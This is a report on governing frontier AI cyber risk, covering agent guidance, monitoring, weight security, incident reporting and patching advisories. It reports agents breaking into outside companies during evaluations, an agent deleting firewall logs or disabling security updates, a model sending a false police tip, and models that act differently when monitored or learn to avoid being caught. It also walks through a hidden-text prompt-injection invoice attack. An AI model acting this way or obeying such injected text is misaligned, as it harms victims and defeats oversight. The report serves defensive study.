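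They also give the developers considerable power. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI has written that it does not think it is practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It wants to use objective criteria and automated checks instead. These would make decisions less arbitrary, but OpenAI would still choose the criteria.

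### Published weights remove these limits

Classifiers, identity checks and usage logs are on the developer's servers, so none of them applies to someone who downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to do all its testing and make its final decision before publication.

This also limits what restrictions on closed models can achieve. If the four-to-seven-month gap AISI found in July held for Mythos Preview, a similar model would have become available for anyone to download between August and November 2026. The delay helps little unless defenders use it to fix their software.

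In February, OpenAI similarly said it expected many models with strong cyber capabilities, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and gave this as a reason to get its own tools to defenders first. Strict limits may also send defenders to less controlled models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that he feared the June shutdown would drive customers to Chinese developers.

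### The Five Eyes guidance on AI agents

Refusals offer less protection once a model can act, because an agent that pays invoices, for example, can lose a company's money without anyone asking it for an exploit. In spring 2026, six agencies from the Five Eyes countries published guidance on such systems, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which divides the risks into five groups.

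| Risk group | What can go wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | A calendar assistant can read everybody's meetings |
| Design and configuration | A weak set-up lets an attacker in or helps an attack spread | A customer support agent relies on permissions it checked at start-up, and an attacker exploits the old approval |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent with the task of keeping a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
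| Structure | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | One agent picks a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an error | Several agents handle a payment, and their scattered logs do not show where it went wrong |

The groups overlap. In one of the behaviour examples, an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. Training the agent to recognise suspicious requests might have prevented this, but denying it permission to delete logs certainly would have, and that is much easier to check.

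The advice covers agents from design to daily use. Designers should give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, so that other systems can tell it apart from its users and other agents. Developers should test it under varied conditions, because agents may behave differently during a test. They should restrict it to a list of approved tools and prevent it from changing its own privileges.

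An organisation that deploys an agent should begin with little access and autonomy and add more only as continued testing supports it. The agent should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, and a person should approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse. The designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this itself could classify its own mistake as minor.

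The guidance lists about 100 recommended practices for these stages without ranking them, which is a lot for a small firm to work through. Such a firm would probably benefit most from the simplest advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to agents, such as dropping a repetitive process that has little value.

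Many organisations have already gone further than this. The agencies write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they recommend extra approvals for "high stakes" actions that a low-risk agent should never take. Presumably they expect some readers to ignore their main advice, and they want to limit the damage. They do not define "low-risk", but they tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

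### An office agent that pays invoices

One scenario in the guidance involves a purchasing agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. In a similar, invented case, a building firm pays 400 invoices a month and keeps $900,000 in its bank account. It sets up an agent to read invoices, match them with orders, pay them and reply to suppliers. To save time, the finance director lets the agent use her own email and bank logins.

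An attacker then sends an invoice that appears to come from the firm's timber supplier. In the attachment, the attacker has hidden text saying that the supplier has changed banks and instructing the agent to pay a $240,000 deposit into the new account and delete the email. The agent receives this text together with its real instructions and may follow it. The payment looks to the bank like one from the finance director, and the firm's records also carry her name, so it may take days to work out what happened.

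Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with little access tricks a trusted agent into using its greater access on their behalf. The attacker did not need to break into the bank or steal a password.

The firm could apply least privilege as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Reads, sends and deletes email as the finance director | Reads a separate invoice mailbox and replies only to approved suppliers |
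| Payments | Any amount to any account | Up to $2,000 each and $20,000 a day, to approved accounts only |
| New bank details | The agent enters them | An employee phones the supplier on a known number, then enters them |
| Login | The finance director's, with no expiry | The agent's own, which expires after each job |
| Records | In the finance director's name | In the agent's name, in a log it cannot change |
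| Most an attacker could take in a day | $900,000 | $20,000 |

The bank and the mail server have to enforce these limits. If the firm only wrote them into the agent's instructions, hidden text that made the agent ignore one instruction could make it ignore the limits too.

The attacker's email now fails because the agent cannot pay the new account or delete the message. An attacker might still trick the agent into overpaying an approved supplier, but the firm could probably recover that money unless the supplier was involved.

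If 60 invoices a month are above the payment limit and take three minutes each to approve, and 12 changes of bank details take ten minutes each, the new limits take five hours of staff time a month, or $2,400 a year at $40 an hour. If a successful attack would otherwise empty the account, the limits save $880,000, so they pay for themselves if the chance of such an attack is above about 0.3% a year.

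The approvals help only if people read what they are approving. An employee who has approved hundreds of correct payments may stop checking, which is a reason to require few approvals.

Even with these limits, the agent moves money without approval, which is hard to call low-risk. Under a strict reading of the guidance, the agent would prepare payments and an employee would release each one. At three minutes per invoice, this would raise staff time from five hours a month to 22. Many firms would probably accept the $20,000 risk instead, which seems reasonable for a firm of this size.

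### What monitoring still misses

Limits on access reduce the damage, but the firm also has to notice when something goes wrong. In March 2026, NIST published a report on how well organisations can do this, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops, which were attended by about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The report is a good guide to which problems experts worry about, but it does not measure how common they are. The workshops also took place in spring 2025, when agents were much less capable.

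The report divides monitoring into six kinds: whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. Across all six, the experts lacked trusted standards and often did not know what to measure.

One difficulty is that logs are scattered across companies. In the building firm's case, the email provider, the AI company and the bank would each hold part of the record, and somebody would have to match the parts to reconstruct a single fraudulent payment. More complete logs would help but would also expose more private information. Anthropic normally requires members of its verification programme to let it retain their data to look for misuse. Some organisations with confidential records may be unable to accept this.

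Information about incidents is also patchy. Each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria, and workshop participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary vulnerability. Companies have little incentive to report either, so the sharing of lessons that the 2023 Guidelines recommend depends largely on goodwill. These gaps make it hard to tell how often agents cause harm, and open-weight models make it harder. Rao and colleagues list the downstream effects of such models as a barrier to measuring large-scale impacts.

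AI systems may act too quickly for the people monitoring them to keep up. Automated monitoring is faster but can be expensive, as OpenAI's monitoring of Astra was. A building firm can afford much less of it than a frontier developer.

According to the report, one barrier specific to security is that an AI system may behave differently when it detects monitoring. The Five Eyes agencies recommend checking whether an agent does what it states it will do, and running regular attack exercises. For example, if an operator planted 50 attacks and the monitor caught 45, the operator would know that the monitor works fairly well against attacks of that kind. The operator would learn much less about attacks that nobody had thought to plant, or about an agent that recognised the exercise and behaved better than usual.

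## Protecting model weights and the developer's own systems

Someone who steals a model's weights from an AI company can use the model without the refusals, identity checks and usage logs described in the last section, so the theft can harm people who have never used the company's products.

Developers also have to protect their own and other people's networks from the agents they train and test. Some of these agents are now good enough at hacking to break into other companies.

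### Why the weights are worth stealing

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the plan of how its numbers fit together, but might work that out from the weights.

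The weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. They fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and may attract attention, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. Most employees who use a model never need to read its weights in full. Even so, RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time. The leaked models came from Meta and Mistral.

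RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and lists 38 ways to steal weights. They range from familiar methods, such as exploiting unpatched software, to bribing an employee or planting a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Strong defenses against one method do not make up for weak defenses against another. For example, a bribed administrator could steal the weights even if the developer's software had no flaws.

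### RAND's five security levels

RAND then defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication; a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or take whatever opportunity they find | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
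| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying difficult; approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; no personal devices near the machines |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

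A company at SL2 has thoroughly implemented basic security measures but has not yet planned for insider threats from its own staff, which RAND considered one of the biggest risks at that level.

Higher levels also need more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has the same chance q of getting through each layer, then:

chance of getting through n layers = q^n

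If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through each layer, they get through two layers 4% of the time, four layers 0.16% of the time, and eight layers about once in 400,000 attempts. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. An administrator who can switch off all eight has to get through only one, which is why so much of the effort at the higher levels goes into limiting what any one person can do.

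The experts disagreed about several of the measures, including the hardware limit at SL4. The idea is to make copying the weights very slow:

time to copy = size of the weights / permitted rate

A hypothetical model has two terabytes of weights. A group of machines that sends customers ten answers a second, at four kilobytes each, needs to send only 40 kilobytes a second. If the group's output were limited to that rate, a thief would need about 19 months to copy the weights through it. But a busy service might run 1,000 such groups, and a thief who controlled them all could copy a different piece from each and finish in about 14 hours. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

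They also disagreed about how many employees should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number to a few tens of people, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Opinions varied most about the strongest attackers. The most extreme views were that SL3 would be enough against anybody and that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

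RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies.

### Where developers stand now

Little public evidence shows which level any developer has reached. *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that developers do not state their levels publicly. The speaker says copies of the weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though developers will probably confine them to data centres over time. A company with such copies would not meet even SL2. This is one speaker's impression, and the talk is undated.

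A company can reasonably keep the details of its defences secret, because they would help an attacker, and still name the attackers it plans for. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a security standard aimed at criminal groups and other non-state attackers. The standard excluded the most sophisticated insiders and states that target the company specifically, so it was probably a little below SL3. In its 2025 policy, Google DeepMind also promised stronger protection of weights for models that reached its cyber threshold.

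SL5 still seems to be a future goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of detailed requirements for data centres, appeared only in 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national programme to reach that level, which would hardly be necessary if companies were already there. Nevo also warns that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If so, the levels will become harder to meet, because measures that stopped a criminal gang in 2024 may not stop one with a model like GPT-6 Astra.

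A company that protects its weights perfectly can still lose much of its lead if someone steals the methods and know-how that make its models better. An employee can give away some of this knowledge in a short conversation, and a visitor can pick it up from a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal it and proposes another five-level scale. The thief still has to pay for training, so this kind of theft causes harm more slowly, but limiting how fast data can leave a building would not prevent it.

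### The EU Code's security goal

The EU Code of Practice contains the most detailed public commitment on protecting model weights and developers' own systems. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this commitment. Meta has not signed, so it must show in another way that it meets the AI Act's requirement to protect its models.

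Each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The goal must also reflect its models' current and expected capabilities. The Code does not name state hackers, but a company with one of the world's best hacking models would find it hard to argue that it did not expect them.

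The listed measures fall into five groups:

- ordinary network security, such as multi-factor authentication and prompt patching;
- protection of the weights, including encryption and a register of every device that holds a copy;
- limits on the people and software that can reach the weights;
- protection against insiders, including a model that tries to copy its own weights out;
- checks that all this works, such as security reviews by outsiders.

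A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change to the EU AI Office. It must also explain how far its defences match international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's study, which the Code gives as an example. European officials can therefore get information about a company's security that is not available to the public. The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

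The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. The requests covered the protection of models against "physical, human and AI-related risks", outside evaluation, and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The Commission has not named the developers it asked about security. A company can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so the answers should be better evidence than a press release, but the public may never see them.

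### How soon developers must tell the EU

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, and that Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed similar events.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Commission officials called these briefings voluntary. Signatories of the Code now have to file a first report by a deadline, and the deadline depends on what their model led to.

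| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must report the incident even if it has only a reasonable suspicion that its model was responsible. It must update the report at least every four weeks while the incident continues and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must identify the victims, describe the chain of events and analyse the cause, including any safeguards that failed. A near miss does not require such a report, but it can require the developer to revise the risk assessment it gave the AI Office before release.

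The deadlines start only when the developer learns that its model was involved, which leaves a large gap. TechRadar reports that last summer an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and nobody noticed for 72 days. A five-day deadline would not have started during that time. Fast reporting therefore depends on developers noticing incidents quickly, which no deadline can guarantee.

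### What the American agencies ask of developers

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published on 16 October 2026, contains ten voluntary practices for managing such incidents. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but companies that only use such agents may also apply them. CISA singled out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

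A control incident is a significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits or human oversight. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. For example, an agent might find an employee's password and try it on a payment system, but fail because the password has expired. The attempt does no harm, but the developer learns that its agents look for passwords and that at least one password was left where an agent could find it.

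Actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor fall outside the new category because an attacker is behind them. According to National Law Review, the test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. Established cybersecurity procedures already cover attacks by people, so the new category is for cases with no attacker.

The distinction is hard to apply in practice. In the first hours, a developer may see only that an agent sent money to a stranger, and may need days to find out whether hidden text caused the transfer. The agencies' definition excludes prompt injection only when it is the "primary cause", so it might still cover an agent that received one hostile instruction and then did much more on its own. Developers would benefit from responding to both kinds of event the same way at first and classifying them later.

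The ten practices fall into five stages.

| Stage | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit what agents can reach, assess the risks and rehearse the response |
| Detect | Define what each agent may do and look for anything else |
| Respond | Stop the activity, keep the evidence and have people verify the main facts |
| Recover | Rebuild from clean copies and check the controls before restarting |
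| Report | Tell the affected organisations, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

Much of this is ordinary incident response, but two items are specific to AI. The first is that the agencies want developers to preserve the model weights and saved training copies as far as an investigation needs them, along with records of the agent's reasoning and of actions the system blocked. Without this evidence, investigators may be unable to establish why an agent acted as it did. But each additional copy of the weights could also be stolen, so developers have to guard the evidence as carefully as the model. National Law Review adds that the records may conflict with a company's privacy obligations and its rules on deleting data.

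The second is what the agencies call "training-safe recovery". They ask developers to respond to an agent's misbehaviour during training in a way that neither reinforces it nor makes it harder to detect next time. The developer may want to train the behaviour away, but a model that loses reward only when somebody catches it may learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to behave. The agencies are right to raise this, although nobody yet has a dependable method for recovering this way.

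### Least privilege, sign-off and outside auditors

The first practice is for developers to apply least privilege to agents and state the limits of each task clearly in the agent's instructions. An agent repairing a program needs a copy of the program and a way to run it, but not the answers evaluators will use to mark its work or the login of the engineer who started the test.

Evaluators have some reason to resist this, because they want to know the most that a model can do, and an agent with few tools will score lower. A tester can often resolve the conflict by setting up realistic tools and targets just for the test, so that the agent has many options but can't reach anything valuable. This takes more work than connecting the agent to existing systems.

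The agencies want a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, though one assessment can cover several runs. Work should start, or restart after an incident, only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. After an incident, the developer should also record the decision to restart and the remaining risk it accepted.

An executive sign-off prevents an engineer from deciding alone to restart a run that has just gone wrong. It also records who accepted which risk, so the executive cannot easily claim later that nobody mentioned the danger. But a sign-off does not by itself make an agent safer. The executive who signs is usually also responsible for the launch date, and the agencies do not define what the executive should require before signing. At a company under commercial pressure, the signature could become a formality.

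The agencies recommend that developers work with independent auditors and evaluators to assess their controls, monitoring and incident detection procedures. An auditor with no stake in the launch date is more likely to report a weak control, as long as the developer does not choose only friendly auditors or suppress their findings.

Johnson describes a dispute about who these auditors should be. Critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits and research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident-response firms. The complaint is partly justified, since investigating a break-in requires specialized methods that established firms have used many times. But those firms may know little about why a model behaves as it does, so these investigations probably need both kinds of expertise.

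Either kind of auditor would have to review an enormous amount of material. METR's president told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their agents during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. An outside team with a few weeks would have the same problem, and would have to use AI tools or examine samples.

### Telling the government and the public

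NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes two activities that people often confuse. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments so that each can learn from the others' mistakes.

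The October practices ask a developer to meet its legal duties first, such as reporting a cybersecurity incident to CISA, and then to voluntarily tell NIST's centre and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which computers it entered. The developer should also publish details, where appropriate, "as early as feasible".

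Near-misses matter because they probably far outnumber serious incidents, and a developer can learn from them before anyone is harmed. Public disclosures may cover only a small part of what happens. Johnson reports that many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

When reporting is voluntary, a company has little reason to disclose an event that no outsider has noticed. A candid report may embarrass the company and help someone sue it. National Law Review predicts that the new definitions will come up in lawsuits, and notes that the practices do not address legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. It advises companies to have a lawyer direct their investigations where appropriate. This is sensible for any one company, but if they all do it, developers may learn less from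 each other's incidents.

### Japan's broader audience

Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, bases its published approach to AI incidents on the premise that "incidents are inevitable". Organisations should therefore detect and limit harm as well as try to prevent it. They should judge a system by its observability (how well people can see what it is doing) and its controllability (how well they can contain it). An organisation that cannot tell how far a problem has spread may have to switch off everything, including the parts that work.

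The Japanese text is for policymakers and for organisations that deploy and operate AI, from senior managers to response teams. Hospitals and banks are therefore among its main readers, whereas the American practices mention such users only in passing. Japan AISI deliberately did not write a list of best practices, so the text is less useful as a checklist. A company that runs agents could use the Japanese criteria to decide what it needs to know about a system, and the American practices to decide what to do when something goes wrong.

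### The organisations that agents harm

In TechRadar, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the October practices are for the companies that run the agents, not for those the agents attack. The organisations affected this year include an Australian government health portal and several unnamed companies. None of them was training or testing an agent at the time. He has an interest in the argument because he sells security services to such organisations, but his main facts support it.

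OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Many organisations delete their security logs after 90 days. A victim that does this and is notified after 84 days has six days left to save its earliest records of the breach. After four months, those records are gone, and the victim may have to rely on the developer's account of what its agent did.

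The objection is somewhat unfair to the agencies, because they tell developers to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through to reach others, and to share timelines and transcripts with incident responders. They also ask developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report problems. But this helps victims only if the developer notices the incident and chooses to follow the advice.

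Other rules mostly send information to a government instead of to the victim.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state | Generally 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | The state | Generally 72 hours |
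| CISA's online form | Any organisation, voluntarily | CISA | None |
| US critical infrastructure law, once its rules apply | Operators of critical infrastructure | CISA | 72 hours |

The CISA form is the easiest for an American victim to use. An organisation can submit it without signing in, and CISA estimates that it takes 30 minutes to complete, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). The November version asks for more specific and consistent descriptions so that CISA can spot related attacks and warn other potential targets. If one AI agent has broken into ten companies, CISA might connect the reports before the agent's developer has noticed anything. Victims must also choose the type of attack from a list that includes malicious software, deception of staff, hacking and insiders. An agent's break-in would usually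 count as hacking, but the victim may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

The critical infrastructure law that Congress passed in 2022 will require some organisations to report cyberattacks. In late September its rules were still not in force and important details were uncertain, according to Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). Under the law, the organisation that suffered the attack must report it, so CISA will learn more about attacks, but an AI developer will not have to tell anyone. A bill in the Senate would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

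The EU Code does slightly more for outsiders. Signatories must tell third parties about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents to the developer or the authorities. The Commission has also opened an online tool for users to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, according to Financial Express. Neither measure requires the developer to warn a victim that has not yet noticed the intrusion.

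Contracts can fill part of the gap. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification and each supplier's responsibilities. For instance, a customer could require its AI supplier to report any incident within three days. But a company that an agent attacks by chance may have no contract with the developer. NIST plans more work on the responsibilities of "model developers, deployers, and users", according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), but that list does not include bystanders.

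## What governments advise organisations that face AI-assisted attacks

Since April 2026, governments have published advice on frontier AI for hospitals, banks, ministries and other organisations that build no AI but may mainly encounter it when someone uses it to attack them. These organisations have no say in how developers test their models or guard the weights, so they can only protect their own networks. Most of the recommended measures are older than the models. The main change is that organisations have to carry them out faster.

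### Why patching speed matters more

Attackers have always been able to study a new patch to find the flaw it fixes, but writing an exploit for it took time. Frontier models can reportedly cut the work of finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit from months to hours, according to the *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) from Singapore's cyber agency, CSA. In November, Google reported at least one operation that no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

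Suppose a firm installs each patch 30 days after its release. Counting from the release date:

days exposed = days until the firm installs the patch − days until an exploit appears

A firm is not exposed if it patches a flaw before an exploit appears. If it takes 30 days to patch and exploits take 40 days to appear, it has ten days to spare. If exploits take five days, the firm is exposed for 25 days, even though it patches as quickly as before. Twenty such flaws a year add up to 500 days of exposure, so on an average day the firm has more than one unpatched flaw that attackers know how to use.

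| When the exploit appears | Exposure if the firm patches in 30 days | Exposure if it patches in 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 40 days after the patch | None | None |
| 5 days after the patch | 25 days | None |
| 7 days before the patch | 37 days | 10 days |

The situation in the last row is plausible. In March the security company Mandiant said that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). With that lag, a firm that installed every patch on the day of its release would still be exposed for a week on average.

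Firms also have more fixes to install. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in its November update and more than 5,100 in the year to that point, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Hackaday reported in October that Microsoft credits AI bug hunting for the increase. Microsoft bundles the fixes so that customers don't have to install each one separately, but a bigger bundle is probably more likely to break something.

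Attackers use very few of these flaws. Of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities that received an official number in 2026, about 200 were on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities by mid-November. The list leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed, but a firm will still get much more protection from its effort by fixing the listed flaws first than by working through all 95,000 in order.

### What the advisories ask for

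Singapore published its advisory on 15 April, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On the same day, Kendall and Jarvis warned British business leaders about AI in an open letter. Australia then advised its own government bodies that frontier AI makes known vulnerabilities, old systems and careless security more dangerous, and called the result a "vulnerability storm" (Australian Government's *Policy Advisory* (2026)).

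NCSC New Zealand's *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026) adapted the Australian text for New Zealand's ministries. Two weeks later, the agency's *Frontier AI* (2026) gave technical staff more detailed advice. On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies addressed boards and executives in a joint statement, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expect frontier models to transform cyberattack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

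| Document | Readers | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall and Jarvis, 15 April | Business leaders | Discuss cyber risk at board meetings, get the Cyber Essentials certificate, join the NCSC's free warning service |
| CSA Singapore, 15 April | Companies | Fix serious flaws on internet-facing systems, turn on multi-factor authentication, disconnect test systems that lack strict access controls |
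| NCSC New Zealand, 4 June | Government bodies | Check compliance with existing rules, confirm which executives are accountable, close gaps that AI-assisted attackers could use |
| NCSC New Zealand, 18 June | Technical staff | Assume that attackers will get in, put fewer systems on the internet, control any AI used to scan code |
| Five Eyes statement, 22 June | Boards and executives | Expose less, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten logins, rehearse for incidents |

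The Five Eyes statement covers all the main themes, and the other documents mostly repeat part of it for a particular audience. The British letter is the least technical. It mentions outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups but gives little further detail, because the certificate contains the requirements. Singapore's advice is the most practical for administrators. It recommends treating a serious patch as an urgent incident instead of routine maintenance, and testing patches in advance on an isolated copy of the system.

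The guidance mentions boards so often because they control budgets and decide how much disruption is acceptable. An administrator can recommend replacing an old payroll server or taking the booking system offline at noon to patch it, but usually needs senior approval to do either.

Only a small part of the advice is specific to AI, and the most useful piece is for organisations that use AI to scan their own code. NCSC New Zealand recommends running the scanner in a sandbox, an isolated environment, preferably with access only to test systems and through an account with no more permissions than it needs. Otherwise the scanner could damage a working system. The organisation should also check whether the service sends its source code to the AI company. It also needs staff with the time to read the results, discard false alarms and fix the underlying causes.

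CSA Singapore also advises that staff look for attacks that progress faster than a human could manage, and be able to respond to stolen passwords within minutes rather than hours.

### Are the basics enough?

Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that AI-driven threats require the same steps as traditional threats. NCSC New Zealand similarly told ministries that they do not need the most advanced models to stay protected.

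The attacks on record mostly support this advice. Many of the victims described earlier had weak passwords or no multi-factor authentication, and CISA found in its November alert that attackers were using familiar techniques more quickly.

Patching cannot protect organisations from zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. This is why NCSC New Zealand tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in. A suspected Chinese espionage group was exploiting a zero-day in VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage their virtual computers, from at least early September. The maker released a fix more than two months later, Help Net Security reported. Other basic measures might have helped, such as keeping the management server off the internet, limiting who can log in, and watching for odd behaviour.

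Two OpenAI models succeeded on AISI's hardest cyber range, which is a further reason for doubt. But that network lacked the latest updates and a security team, so the result is not evidence that models can beat an organisation that follows all of the advice.

The claim is therefore mostly right about which measures to take, but it could mislead a board that hears it as reassurance. The firm that patches in 30 days would probably have said it was already doing the basics, yet it is exposed for 25 days at a time.

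### Directive 26-04 sets deadlines

American civilian agencies have to meet fixed deadlines. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack. The directive combines and updates two older ones. For each vulnerability, an agency answers four questions:

- Is it on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
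- Can strangers reach the affected system over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
- Would the exploit give an attacker total control of the software, or all the information on the system?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers, which reduce to six rules.

| On the list? | Answers to the other three questions | Deadline |
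|---|---|---|
| Yes | At least two are yes | 3 days |
| Yes | One or none is yes | 14 days |
| No | All three are yes | 3 days |
| No | Reachable, plus one other yes | 14 days |
| No | Reachable only, or automatable but not reachable | 60 days |
| No | Neither reachable nor automatable | Next major upgrade |

In the first row, if the attacker would also get total control, the agency must check whether somebody has already broken in, because patching the vulnerability does not remove an intruder.

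Under the directive, an agency has three days to fix a remote-access server whose login page skips the password check, even if nobody has yet reported an attack. The deadline is short because strangers can reach the server, a program can attack it automatically, and the attacker gets total control. A flaw in an internal drawing program that attackers can exploit only by hand can wait for the next upgrade. Much of the directive's value comes from letting agencies postpone such work, which frees staff for urgent cases.

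AI affects the third question most directly. If a model can automate an attack that used to need a skilled person, the deadline for fixing an unlisted flaw falls from 14 days to three when the flaw gives total control of a reachable system. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, goes further and tells providers to assume that attackers can automate every exploit unless there is evidence otherwise (FedRAMP (2026)). Providers that do not follow its new rules will lose their approval after 7 March 2027.

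Agencies had until 7 August to update their policies and must start meeting the new deadlines by 7 December. CISA was already setting three-day deadlines before then. In November it gave agencies three days to fix a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. On some Linux systems, the flaw let in anyone who typed a long enough password.

Lawyers at Wiley called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). They point out that agencies may lack the information to answer the questions, and that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch or that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. They also worry that the schedule will be treated as a standard for every company, although it binds only federal agencies.

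Agencies were struggling with the older deadlines too. A security specialist in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* says the list has more than 1,600 entries and agencies are missing the due dates.

### The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle

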